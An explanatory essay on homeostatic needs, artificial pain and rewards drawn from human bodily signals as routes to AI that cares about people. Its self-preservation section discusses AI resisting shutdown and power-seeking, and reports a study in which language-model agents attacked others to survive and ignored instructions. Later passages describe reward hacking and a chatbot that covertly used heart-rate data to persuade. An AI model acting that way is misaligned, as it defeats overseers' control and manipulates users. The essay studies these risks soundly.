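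Earlier models calculated reward by multiplying the size of a meal by the level of hunger, so a bigger meal was always better for a hungry animal. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an agent 4 units below its set point gets a reward of 16 from a meal of 4 units, 12 from a meal of 6 and nothing from a meal of 8. They propose using this rise and fall in reward to test their theory against the older models.

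The agent also avoids gambles. When it is 4 units below its set point, a certain meal of 2 units is worth 12, but an even chance of 4 units or nothing is worth only 8 on average. Keramati and Gutkin explain that frequent small deviations are better for a body than rare large ones, which might kill it.

With *m* = 1, each need contributes separately, so thirst has no effect on the value of food. In real animals it does, and Keramati and Gutkin reproduce the effect by requiring *n* > *m* > 1. Setting *n* = 4 and *m* = 2 leaves every number in the table unchanged but makes the reward for meeting one need depend on the others. An agent that is 4 units short of food and not thirsty still gets a reward of 12 from the meal. If it is also 4 units short of water, the same meal is worth only about 6.

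Their main result is that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as stable as possible. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the proof takes one line of algebra. Add up all the future rewards, with each step discounted by γ, and most of the terms combine:

total discounted reward = *D*(start) − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

The agent can't change its starting drive, so it can get more reward only by keeping its drive lower from then on. This depends on discounting, because if γ were 1, the last term would disappear and an agent could starve itself for a month without losing any reward, as long as it ate properly afterwards.

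The guarantee also requires that reward come only from reducing the drive. To model foods rich in fat, sugar or salt, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant bonus, *T*, for eating them. Their simulated agent then settles above its set point and keeps eating enough to stay there. With the squared drive and a bonus of 3, an agent at its set point would get a reward of 2 for eating one more unit of food. An engineer who added bonuses for useful work to a homeostatic AI would be adding terms like *T*, and the system would no longer settle where its needs alone would put it.

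### What agents with needs have learned

Agents with this reward learn to act before anything is wrong. Keramati and Gutkin tested this against an older experiment in which researchers injected animals with ethanol every day after a distinctive cue. The ethanol lowered the animals' temperature significantly on the first day, but this effect gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to respond to the cue in the same way. It could start warming itself or do nothing, and it came to prefer warming itself even though its temperature was still ideal. A thermostat can't do this, because it responds only after the temperature has changed.

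They also examined how an agent could learn that extreme states are dangerous without first dying in one. They simulated 100,000 agents that began 30 units from the set point with no prior knowledge and moved one unit up or down on each of 1,500 trials. None strayed further than 61 units, because each step outward brought a small punishment that made another step outward less likely. This is reassuring for bodies that change gradually, but less so for an AI with access to its own power supply, which could make a fatal mistake in one step.

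*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews the work that followed. In simulations, agents that had to reach food learned to move their whole bodies without any reward for movement. Others have learned from camera images, and the review reports that the method also works on a physical robot. Some agents should accept a period of discomfort for a later benefit, much as a body runs a fever to clear an infection. The review also describes a 2023 study in which Dulberg and others split one agent into several, each responsible for a single need, and had them compete to choose the next action. The divided agent coped better with a complex, changing environment.

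All of these agents learned to look after themselves without a programmer telling them how, but this leaves open whether needs lead to any concern for others. Yoshida and colleagues suggest extending the theory to social life. For example, a timer that made isolation unpleasant could give an AI a reason to seek people out, though it wouldn't necessarily treat them well. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) goes further by connecting the needs of separate agents.

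### Which needs a program could have

A robot could need to keep its battery charged and its joints and casing intact, but it is less obvious what a program on a server should need. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes that an AI should monitor its own operating state, starting with its energy and how well its optimisation is going, and use these readings both as its main reward and to control its behaviour. The readings might determine, for example, when it explores and when it relies on what it knows. Programmers already reward some systems for curiosity, but that reward depends on novelty in the outside world. An internal need would keep guiding the system when nothing new was happening. Most of the work would still be defining the internal environment and how it interacts with the rest of the system.

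*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* requires that the variables representing bodily needs be fundamental to whether the agent can function at all. The agent must also be vulnerable, meaning that recovery gets harder as its condition gets worse, just as a starving animal is too weak to hunt well. A variable called "energy" would fail this test if it could fall to zero with no effect on the program.

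Programmers could give an AI a bodily need in software. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, describe a simulated agent that must collect a resource to keep its eyesight sharp. If it neglects the resource, its eyesight worsens and the resource becomes harder to find. They treat embodiment as a matter of degree, with ordinary simulated agents near one end and living organisms at the other.

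A second difficulty is that an AI in a data centre usually can't do much about its own condition. Technicians keep the power on and replace failed disks. If nothing the AI does affects a need, it can't learn anything from that need. Giving it control over its own electricity or hardware would solve this, but many safety researchers would rather it didn't have that control.

The alternative is to choose variables that the AI can affect through its ordinary work. The equation allows this because it works for any quantity with a set point. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal that people value money by setting financial goals, which act as set points. A programmer could similarly give the AI a need to answer a certain number of questions each day. The AI would stop once it met this quota. But the quota would be a goal chosen by a programmer, and Man and Damasio wanted machines to have needs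 because they thought a machine's goals should not come from outside.

### Artificial pain

Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, would begin with pain. Asada (2019), in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots*, puts forward a hypothesis in five steps:

1. Engineers build a nervous system for pain into a robot, so that it can feel pain.
2. The robot develops a mirror neuron system, circuits that respond in the same way to its own actions and experiences and to those of others, and through it feels others' pain.
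3. Empathy develops, from simple emotional contagion to compassion.
4. A primitive morality emerges.
5. The robot becomes a moral agent, and people may owe it moral consideration in return.

The engineering so far covers part of the first step. Asada's group built a soft touch sensor, a small rubber cylinder containing a disk filled with iron particles. Pressing the rubber moves the disk and changes the readings of four coils underneath, which the sensor uses to estimate the force in three directions. Hitting the sensor with a hammer produced a much sharper signal than rubbing it with a finger. The group has since connected touch sensors to Affetto, a robot that looks like a child's head and can signal emotions in response to touch (Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain*).

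Asada's design goes beyond a sensor that can tell a hammer from a finger, because it copies two separate human pain pathways. One carries the location, strength and quality of a pain, and the other carries its unpleasantness and the urge to make it stop. Rubbing a sore spot would weaken the robot's pain signal, as it does in people, so the robot could learn to relieve its own pain. It would later remember what had helped and do the same for someone else.

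Asada cites a brain-imaging study by Tania Singer and others, who scanned people while someone they loved was in pain. Empathy activated only the regions involved in the unpleasantness of pain, not those that register where and how it hurts. If that is right, robots have the sensory part of pain but lack the part involved in empathy. Asada lists connecting the two as an unsolved problem, and he calls the robot's moral behaviour "a story of fantasy" for now.

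*Evolving robot empathy towards humans with motor disabilities through artificial pain generation* describes an earlier, more direct attempt to connect a robot's pain to a person's. A robot watches someone move a sore shoulder and maps the motion onto its own arm. If it predicts that the joint will enter a region marked as painful, it generates synthetic pain and responds to the person. The robot uses something like fault detection to interpret another body. But the mapping works because a shoulder and a robot arm move alike, so it would not help with grief or nausea.

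Yue (2022) objects in *The Making of Imago Hominis* that Asada has no empirical evidence that a robot with such a nervous system would feel pain or become aware of the suffering of others. The objection is fair. Nobody knows how to test whether a robot feels pain, but researchers could test whether a robot with artificial pain learns to reduce people's pain, by comparing it with a robot that has the same sensors but no pain signal.

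### From looking after oneself to looking after others

The 2025 paper by Christov-Moore and colleagues, which Damasio also co-wrote, contains the most detailed argument that needs would lead to care. It begins with two conditions for a machine to be mortal. The machine's sensors, decision-making and moving parts must belong to the world it acts in, so that events can damage them. Some states must also be final, with no reset. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program that "dies" starts again a moment later, so dying only affects its score.

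A mortal machine needs a way to avoid danger in a world it can't fully predict. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that the best general strategy is to keep many options open. They measure this with empowerment, which is high when an agent's actions can bring about many different futures and zero when its actions make no difference. Empowerment is zero in death and in any state that makes death certain, so an agent that tries to maximise its empowerment over a long period will avoid both.

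Other agents matter because they can add or remove options. Two agents that pool their resources and information can usually reach more futures than either could alone, so each has a reason to keep the other in working order.

So far, the agent has only self-interest. To explain how it could also care about others, Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that the boundary of a mortal agent's self isn't fixed. The agent learns what belongs to it from what it can predict and coordinate with, so it may come to treat a reliable partner as part of the self it maintains. They point out that social animals quickly identify with others who imitate them or move in time with them, and they suggest a "slippery slope" from coordination to care.

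The self-interested part of the argument holds only while the agent depends on others, as they acknowledge by limiting the claim to sufficiently interdependent settings. Today's AI systems depend on people for nearly everything, but an AI that could run its own power stations would not. The part about the boundary is meant to hold even for such an AI. But if agents extend themselves to include whatever is reliable and easy to coordinate with, an AI's most natural partner is another copy of itself, because people are slower and often change their minds.

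Empowerment also differs from welfare, since a lonely millionaire can have plenty of options and still be unhappy. An AI that protected people's options would respect their freedom, which matters a lot, but it might not detect that they were unhappy. Christov-Moore and colleagues outline how researchers could test the argument with reinforcement learning, but report no experiment.

There is some evidence that needs can compete with care. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that a shortage of energy hinders helping behaviour in animals. They call such findings an intriguing challenge to the homeostatic theory but think the theory can accommodate them. The version with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2 would predict this effect if helping others satisfied a separate need, because severe hunger would then make helping less rewarding, just as thirst halved the value of the meal. An AI with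 needs might therefore be kindest when its other needs were met.

### Whether only a living body will do

Some people would say that all these designs don't go far enough, because only a living body can have real needs. When a variable labelled "glucose" falls to zero in a computer's memory, no cell starves. The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties consciousness to the regulation of a living body, and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett holds that the brain constructs emotions from its predictions about the body. Christov-Moore and colleagues came close to this objection in 2025 when they wrote that robust alignment might emerge only from something that experiences the conditions of embodiment.

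The view conflates claims about consciousness, intelligence and values. Seth's claim is about consciousness. If he is right, a program with simulated hunger feels nothing, but it might still learn to behave exactly as a hungry animal would. A reinforcement learner's preferences depend on the size and timing of its rewards, and a simulated body can produce the same rewards at the same times as a real one.

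Byrnes thinks that an AI needs some way to act in order to be intelligent, such as being able to call up a particular book and open it at a particular passage, but not a whole body. He mentions Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed Irish author and poet who was quadriplegic all his life. Nolan's case shows that people can think well without moving much, but not that they can do so without bodily needs, because a paralysed person still gets hungry and tired. If some part of embodiment does turn out to matter for intelligence, Byrnes would add it in software, with a virtual body or even virtual hormones.

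For values, Barrett's theory matters more than Seth's. If emotions are built from predictions about the body, an AI with no body would lack the material for them, though predictions about a simulated body might serve instead. To rule out a simulated body, someone would have to show that learning depends on the physical source of a signal as well as on the signal itself.

Keramati and Gutkin discuss an older experiment in which thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. Pecking the yellow key delivered water to the mouth for one group, and the same amount straight to the stomach through a tube for the other. The first group soon switched to the yellow key and kept pecking until they had drunk enough. The second group showed no interest in it, though water in the stomach relieves thirst just as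 well. When the experimenters delivered water by both routes, the animals stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions.

So relieving a need taught the animals nothing when they couldn't taste or feel the water going in. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain bases reward on an estimate of how much a drink will help, which it makes from the drink's taste and feel in the mouth before the body absorbs it. In their model, this estimate replaces the true effect in the reward equation. This explains why dopamine neurons respond to food at once, and may explain why animals like sweeteners with no calories.

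This is a problem for the stronger view, because the animals learned to peck from a signal from the mouth rather than from the body's actual recovery, and an engineer could supply a signal like that. But the body also corrects the estimates, a role the experiment doesn't exclude. Yoshida and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer drinks that rehydrated them better. That study's researchers traced a pathway that carries information about fluid balance from the hypothalamus to the dopamine system. Information about the body's true state therefore does reach the learner, even if it arrives later than the taste.

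A simulated body could correct estimates in the same way, as long as its variables changed by fixed rules that the AI couldn't edit. None of these experiments compared a living body with a simulated one, so they can't refute the stronger view. But they do suggest that a body influences learning through signals, and supporters of that view would need to say what else it contributes.

### Needs and self-preservation

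Many AI safety researchers regard self-preservation as one of the most dangerous motives an AI could have, since a system that wants to survive has a reason to resist shutdown. Man and Damasio want to build that motive in, and Christov-Moore and colleagues (2025) accept that their agents would have it. The other main part of Christov-Moore and colleagues' design is just as worrying, because an agent that tries to maximise its control over the future is close to what people mean by a power-seeking AI.

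The reward equation alone is less alarming than this suggests. Suppose shutdown ends the stream of rewards, so the future after it is worth 0. An agent at its set point starts with a drive of 0. By the formula for total reward, staying on is worth 0 minus any deviations ahead, so the agent gains nothing by resisting. An agent 4 units below its set point could gain by resisting, because it starts with a drive of 16 and can still earn up to 16 by eating.

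The result changes if the programmers treat shutdown as the energy level falling to zero. With a set point of 20 units, an agent switched off at its set point would lose 400 points of reward. It would have a strong reason to resist shutdown and, since these agents learn to anticipate, to prepare well in advance.

Fear of shutdown is therefore a design choice. A programmer could leave it out by never counting an authorised shutdown as a deviation, and could also give the AI needs that take few resources to satisfy. But even an agent with modest needs could want to secure its supplies against every conceivable threat, which might take a great deal of power. And if the AI has no reason to avoid its own end, it is no longer mortal in the sense that Christov-Moore and colleagues require, so their argument that it would come to care for others doesn't apply.

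In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested current language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a simulated grid world with patches of food. Moving used 2 units of energy per step and staying still used 1, and an agent whose energy reached zero died. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or attack others and take their energy. The models received these rules but no instruction to survive.

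In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in half. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3% of trials, while GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared. In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when the path crossed lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time, with or without poison.

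These percentages are all multiples of a sixth, and the spread in the results fits six trials per condition, so 83.3% means five attacks. Six trials are enough to show that the behaviour occurs but not to rank the models. When the instructions presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five in six trials to one in six, though Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in half of its trials.

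Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on large amounts of text gives models habits that favour survival. The models may instead have been continuing a familiar kind of story about scarcity, which would help explain why calling the scenario a game made such a difference to GPT-4o. Either way, energy was only a word in the instructions, and nobody had trained these models with rewards for keeping it up, so the experiment can't show what real homeostatic training would do. But some models already behave as if they were trying to survive, so an engineer who added a reward for staying alive would probably strengthen an existing habit.

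### Needs and suffering

If artificial pain worked as Asada hopes, his robots would feel pain. *Artificial consciousness* reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium until 2050 on research into artificial consciousness, because a conscious machine might be able to suffer. The proposal would cover Asada's robots and probably the feeling machines of Man and Damasio. It doesn't obviously cover every system with a set point, since a thermostat has one and few people worry that thermostats suffer.

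Supporters of simulated needs could reply that their systems would feel nothing. Anyone who thinks only the reward signal matters can say this, because the equation works with or without experience. The reply is harder for Christov-Moore and colleagues to make, because they blamed the sociopathy of today's AI on its lack of feeling. They can't claim both that empathy requires real feeling and that the machine's pain is harmless because it isn't real.

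*Artificial consciousness* also describes a more hopeful possibility, that a machine could be conscious without suffering, in something like the meditative states of the Buddhist tradition. Metzinger has discussed this idea, as have Agarwal and Edelman. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and it is unclear whether a machine detached from its own pain would also be detached from everyone else's.

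A more practical precaution would be to keep the AI's needs nearly satisfied at all times, so that any suffering would be slight. But this would leave the AI very little reward to learn from, because the most an agent can gain by recovering is the drive it has built up. In the worked example, a meal gives a reward of 12 to an agent that is 4 units short and no reward to one that is 1 unit short.

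## Taking the signal from human bodies and human data

Supporters of the third proposal would rely on people's hunger and pain instead of building equivalents into an AI. A cook who has lost the sense of taste can still learn which dishes are good by watching the diners. If an AI could similarly learn from people's reactions, engineers would not have to decide what a program on a server should need, or worry that it suffers when those needs are unmet.

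The proposal also avoids two common faults in substitute triggers. An engineered detector may fire at the wrong things, and a fixed bonus for sugar ignores how hungry the child is. A diner's smile depends partly on what the diner tastes and how hungry the diner is. It is harder to say whether an AI that learned from the smile would come to care about the diner.

### Learning from pulses and faces

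When people are startled or anxious, their bodies divert blood from the hands and feet to the muscles and vital organs, which weakens the pulse in the fingertips. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) used this reaction to train a simulated car. Four licensed drivers each spent about 20 minutes steering through a virtual maze of walls and ramps with a pulse sensor on one finger. McDuff and Kapoor then trained a neural network to predict the strength of the pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the driver's view of the maze. Once trained, the network could make these predictions without a driver, and it gave low values for tight turns and nearby walls, whether or not a collision followed.

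The prediction became part of the car's reward:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse strength

The constant λ sets the balance. The numbers below are invented to show how it works when the task reward is speed.

| Situation | Speed | Predicted pulse | Reward at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 0.25 | Reward at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked in the open | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
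| Brisk driving, clear path | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.9 |
| Full speed into a bend | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.3 |

The car does best by taking the bend at full speed if speed is its only reward, and by staying parked if the pulse is. In McDuff and Kapoor's experiments, a car with a low λ similarly stayed safe by hardly moving. λ values around 0.25 worked best. On all three of their tasks (keeping up speed, getting far from the start and reaching a goal), a car with a mixed reward learned faster than one with the task reward alone, even though both lost 10 points for a crash.

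McDuff and Kapoor trained another car with the exact distance to the nearest wall in place of the pulse, to test whether the network had only learned to measure that distance. This car did worse on the speed task. They think the network had also learned about context, such as the danger of turning at speed.

The network is a learned predictor much like those in Byrnes's theory, except that it predicts a person's innate reaction instead of its own. The main results required only about 24 minutes of one man's pulse data. But his pulse reflected fear of crashing his own car, and the maze contained only walls and ramps, so the experiment doesn't show whether a driver's fear for a pedestrian would transfer as well.

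Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used people's pleasure as the signal. They started with Sketch RNN, a program that draws simple pictures of things such as cats and crabs, and showed 334 of its sketches to 28 people over the web. Software scored the viewers' expressions from webcam video. In a pilot study, viewers had given higher ratings to sketches that made them look content and lower ratings to sketches that made them frown in concentration. Jaques and colleagues trained one network to predict the viewers' expressions from the list of numbers that Sketch RNN turns into a drawing, and a second network to adjust those numbers to improve the predicted expression.

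They then asked 79 people to choose between sketches from the original and retrained programs, without saying which was which. The retrained program won 2,843 times and the original 1,770 times. Its cats had larger, smiling faces and whiskers.

Jaques and colleagues argue that an AI motivated by the satisfaction people express would be less likely to act against human interests. But in their own recordings, people's expressions did not always reflect how satisfied they were with the sketches they saw. One viewer smiled broadly at a sketch that was no better than a scribble. Some people smiled at the idea of an AI drawing pictures, or at their own faces on the webcam, and earlier research had found that people often smile when they are frustrated. Viewers also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen. In the experiment, choices between sketches provided an independent check on the smiles,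 which a product that learned from smiles alone would lack.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had 17 people watch a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay rose and fell with the taxi's earnings. Nobody asked them to teach the network, and they knew only that the researchers were recording their reactions. Cui and colleagues then trained a network to work out from a few moments of face and head movement which of the three events had just happened, using the taxi's actual events as the correct answers.

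The network ranked the three events by value significantly better than chance. In a live test with ten new onlookers, the taxi used their reactions to update its estimates of which objects were worth hitting, and it did better than a taxi driving at random in nine sessions. Because the network received information only about faces, not the taxi, Cui and colleagues could also test it on people watching a robot sort rubbish. Its ranking of eight robot performances correlated fairly well with the true ranking (0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

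Six of the researchers had first attempted the task themselves, with the objects' identities hidden. Five did better than chance, but only one by a statistically reliable margin. So faces do contain the information, but even people find it hard to extract without context. The onlookers were also paid by the fare and had no particular reason to wince on the passenger's behalf, so the network learned how people look when they gain or lose money.

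### Reading the brain directly

People can hide or fake a facial expression, but their brains respond automatically when they see a mistake. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) explains the appeal of these small electrical responses, called error-related potentials, which scalp electrodes can detect without interrupting what the person is doing.

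In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) added error-related brain signals to the reward of a simulated robot arm that had to move an object past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability *p* that a human observer had just seen an error, and the arm received an extra reward of α × (0.5 − *p*), where α set the weight of the brain signal. If the decoder was 80% confident of an error and α was 0.3, the arm lost 0.09 points. The arm's average success rate was 22% without the brain signals, 37% with α at 0.3 and 14% with α at 0.5. Kim and colleagues suggest that too much weight amplifies the noise in the signals and makes the arm overcautious. The simulated car became timid for a similar reason, and the problem may be general. A learner can use a signal of fear or error mostly to learn what to avoid, so it also needs some other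 reward that gives it a reason to act.

Results varied enormously between runs, which these averages don't show. The recordings also came from an existing dataset of twelve people watching a robot, so nobody was watching the simulated arm as it trained. Kim and colleagues don't make clear how brain responses to one robot's mistakes were matched to another robot's mistakes, and the result is hard to interpret until someone explains this. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) goes further and reports that an arm trained with brain signals did about as well as one trained with a detailed, hand-designed reward.

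Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used infrared light to measure blood flow in the front of the brain while 25 people watched or controlled a robot arm and two simple video games. This method tolerates movement better than electrodes do. Classifiers trained on the recordings distinguished good performance from bad with an average F1 score of 67% (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms), but the score fell to 46% when separating good, mediocre and terrible performance. Scores improved when the classifiers had some data from the person whose recordings they were classifying. The signal lags behind events by five to seven seconds, which would make it awkward for teaching a fast-moving robot. The researchers have not yet trained an agent with it.

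The measuring equipment has improved since 2018, but the tasks are still small. In all of these experiments, people reacted to a machine's performance at a job. None of the researchers examined whether a machine trained this way treated anyone better.

### Rewards from the user's health

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI should learn from a much wider range of signals, and criticises what it calls human prejudgement. For example, an expert usually rates health advice before anyone has followed it. An AI trained on such ratings can't discover advice that works better than the expert would expect, because the expert would mark it down.

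Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which come from measuring what happens after the AI acts. A health assistant's reward might combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A user could also report whether a cake tasted good, or how much a headache hurt. In each case, the user's body supplies the signal. They list hunger, pleasure and pain among the quantities an AI could learn from, alongside profit, exam results and carbon dioxide levels.

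An AI trained to optimize a single measurement would be of limited use, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that adapts. A neural network would take the AI's interactions with the user and the world as input and output a single number as the reward. It might base the reward on heart rate, sleep and steps if the user wanted help getting fit, or on exam results if the user wanted to learn Spanish. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then be used to adjust the network, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a great deal of learning from measurements.

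Taking the signal from a human body could give an AI something close to hunger without a body of its own. Keramati and Gutkin's drive equation doesn't require the quantities to belong to the agent. A health assistant could calculate the drive from the user's blood sugar and temperature. It would then get a reward for suggesting lunch when the user was hungry, but not when the user was full. This reward wouldn't depend on the condition of anyone who wasn't wearing a sensor.

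Byrnes replied to Silver and Sutton in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents that resemble the game-playing program MuZero more than today's language models. But he strenuously disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare. He thinks the usual practice of correcting an agent's reward function after it misbehaves will eventually fail catastrophically. Silver and Sutton's plan to let user feedback "identify and correct any misalignment" looks like a version of that practice. It works as long as users can see what has gone wrong and the agent can't prevent the correction.

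The health assistant shows why corrections would be necessary. Its reward depends on a reading from a watch, which could be changed by exercise, but also by taking a drug that slows the heart or putting the watch on a fitter person. Researchers call exploiting such shortcuts reward hacking. A user who noticed would complain, and the reward network would adjust. But the user's satisfaction is also a measurement, and an assistant could raise it just by being reassuring.

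In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes attributes part of the problem to programmers writing reward functions in code instead of natural language. An AI rewarded for the watch's pulse reading could score well by having a fitter person wear the watch, which the ordinary meaning of "help me get fit" rules out. Silver and Sutton's reward network might narrow this gap between the reward and the request, because it would receive the user's request as well as the readings. It would then have to understand what people mean by their requests, and the obvious way to learn that is from human writing.

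### Ratings as a stand-in for approval

Language models already learn from human reactions, though more deliberate ones. After its initial training on text, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Judging everything the model writes would take people too long, so engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, describes the reward model as a language model that engineers can keep refining with new comparisons.

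The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. The standard formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

probability that people prefer answer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

People should choose A over B about 73% of the time if A scores one point higher, and about 95% of the time if it scores three points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Engineers then train the language model to write answers that score well. A large adjustment based on a noisy estimate can ruin the model, so they generally use algorithms that keep each adjustment small. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves.

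Preference training is the nearest thing current AI has to Byrnes's Approval Reward, because its reward model learns to predict someone else's reaction to what the AI has just done. Unlike Approval Reward, however, the basic form of preference training counts every rater's choice equally, although *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) stresses that these choices are noisy, subjective and vary from person to person. Raters also judge an answer, while Approval Reward comes from what someone feels about the person who gave the answer.

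The formula also differs from approval in that it uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. If a rater reads two insulting answers and picks the milder one, the reward model learns that the milder answer was better, but not that the rater disliked both. A child can tell from a parent's scowl that the parent disapproves. Engineers can compensate by including polite answers in other comparisons, but each single choice contains less information than a facial expression would.

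Raters also have time to think, so their choices may differ from their first reactions. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tried to capture less deliberate reactions in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. They note that only 1–3% of users ever click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They recorded the mouse movements of 59 consenting online workers and used webcams to track where the workers looked while reading answers from language models. Reward models given only the text predicted the workers' preferences 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the mouse and eye data raised this to 64%, and language models trained on the resulting predictions improved nearly three times as much.

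Mouse data was more useful than eye data, partly because people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer. This suggests that the system was mainly detecting how much of an answer someone had read. Attention is a reasonable clue to preference when people are choosing between two encyclopaedia-style answers, but it would be a poor clue to approval in general, since people also read threats and insults to the end.

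### Whether a concept of pain is enough

Some people would say that measuring pulses and eye movements is unnecessary because human writing already contains human values. People write about what hurts, whom it hurts and what a decent person does about it. To predict such writing well, a language model has to learn how pain works in human life, and it learns this for grief and nausea as easily as for a sore shoulder. Training on human ratings then favours the answers that a considerate person would give. If this is right, the model has already learned what a child learns from the body's triggers, and engineers don't need to replace them.

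This is a strong argument about knowledge. A language model that reads a description of a wince can usually tell whether a friend or a cartoon character is wincing, and it can recognize unhappiness in an email without seeing the writer's face or hearing their voice.

But an AI can use knowledge of people's feelings for any purpose, including persuasion. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in virtual reality headsets argued with a chatbot that opposed their view on a topic. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on changes in the person's heart rate and pupil size, and was told to infer the person's state and adjust its tone without mentioning the sensors. Before they learned about this, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data than when it didn't. Across the whole study, they moved toward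 its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without it.

The chatbot without the signals also lacked the instructions to think about the person's state, so the instructions may account for some of the effect. In an earlier test, judges noticed emotional adaptation in 15% of cases when the chatbot had only the instructions, in 3% when it had only the data, and in nearly all when it had both. Either way, how a system uses a bodily signal depends on its objective. The chatbot used its ability to interpret feelings to win an argument because that was its task, while McDuff and Kapoor's car used a similar signal to avoid crashes.

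Masumori and Ikegami's grid world gives a second reason for doubt. All the models presumably knew what dying was, yet some attacked their neighbour and one shared its energy instead. There were few trials, but the results fit the idea that something other than the concept of dying determines how a model acts on it.

It would be more impressive if a model gave something up to avoid pain, but it might still have no aversion to pain. Suppose the rules of a game describe one move as painful, and a model accepts a lower score to avoid it, more readily as the described pain gets worse. The model would then have a concept of pain that comes in degrees and that it can weigh against other things. But it could be making the trade on a character's behalf, imitating the many people in stories, advice columns and philosophy papers who give up money to avoid being hurt. The result would also concern only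 the model's own supposed pain, and someone can carefully avoid their own pain without minding other people's.

In practice, it may not matter whether the model cares or only imitates someone who does, as long as it keeps imitating. A difference would show up in situations the text and ratings did not cover, or after further training with a different reward. The labelling approach that Byrnes favours would use the concept of pain more directly, by attaching a reward to it.

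### Learning values from a culture

Someone might object that children don't become kind by reading about kindness. They have innate rewards, and learn to value people's company and approval because it feels good. Byrnes, who holds a version of this view, thinks people imitate others because they want to, either because they see that it gets them something or because they admire the person. If so, human imitation depends on innate rewards, including the social ones that an AI lacks.

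A reader challenged Byrnes on this point, drawing on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who argues that many human mental skills are "cognitive gadgets" that children learn from their culture. Children who learn a language also pick up assumptions about who is responsible for what, and nobody seems to reward them for each one. If they absorb concern for others in the same way, then innate rewards matter less in humans than Byrnes supposes, and a language model's training looks less strange. The reader's main example was object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight.

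Byrnes had a good answer to the example: a study in which newly hatched chicks behaved as if they understood object permanence without ever having met another animal. He also argued that kindness can't be just a background assumption, because people in every culture have realized they could be cruel or dishonest. Each person therefore has to choose, and does so according to what they want.

The second argument seems right about people. A child can fully understand what counts as kind and still prefer to pull the cat's tail. But culture could also shape what people want, and Byrnes's own theory allows for this, since what earns approval depends on what the people nearby already admire. The argument is also weaker for language models. A model that has learned by imitation doesn't need a separate desire to imitate, because its training directly adjusts it to write what a person would write,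 so cultural absorption may describe a language model better than it describes a child.

Other training can override values acquired this way. The more an AI learns from rewards for results, the less its behaviour has to resemble anything people have written. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is heading toward the extreme case. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training. Such a system would begin without any human culture to absorb, so any concern it developed for people would have to come from its rewards and its dealings with them.

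## Is there a simple innate detector for faces and voices to copy?

An AI with no human culture to learn from would need something else to make it notice people. In Byrnes's circuit, the person detectors do this, but his argument that they exist doesn't establish what they respond to, which an engineer would need to know. If babies are born with a rough template of a face, a camera and an image classifier can do the same job. But babies might learn to look at faces because people feed, stroke and talk to them. A face classifier would then copy the result of that learning without the rewards that produced it.

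### What newborns follow with their eyes

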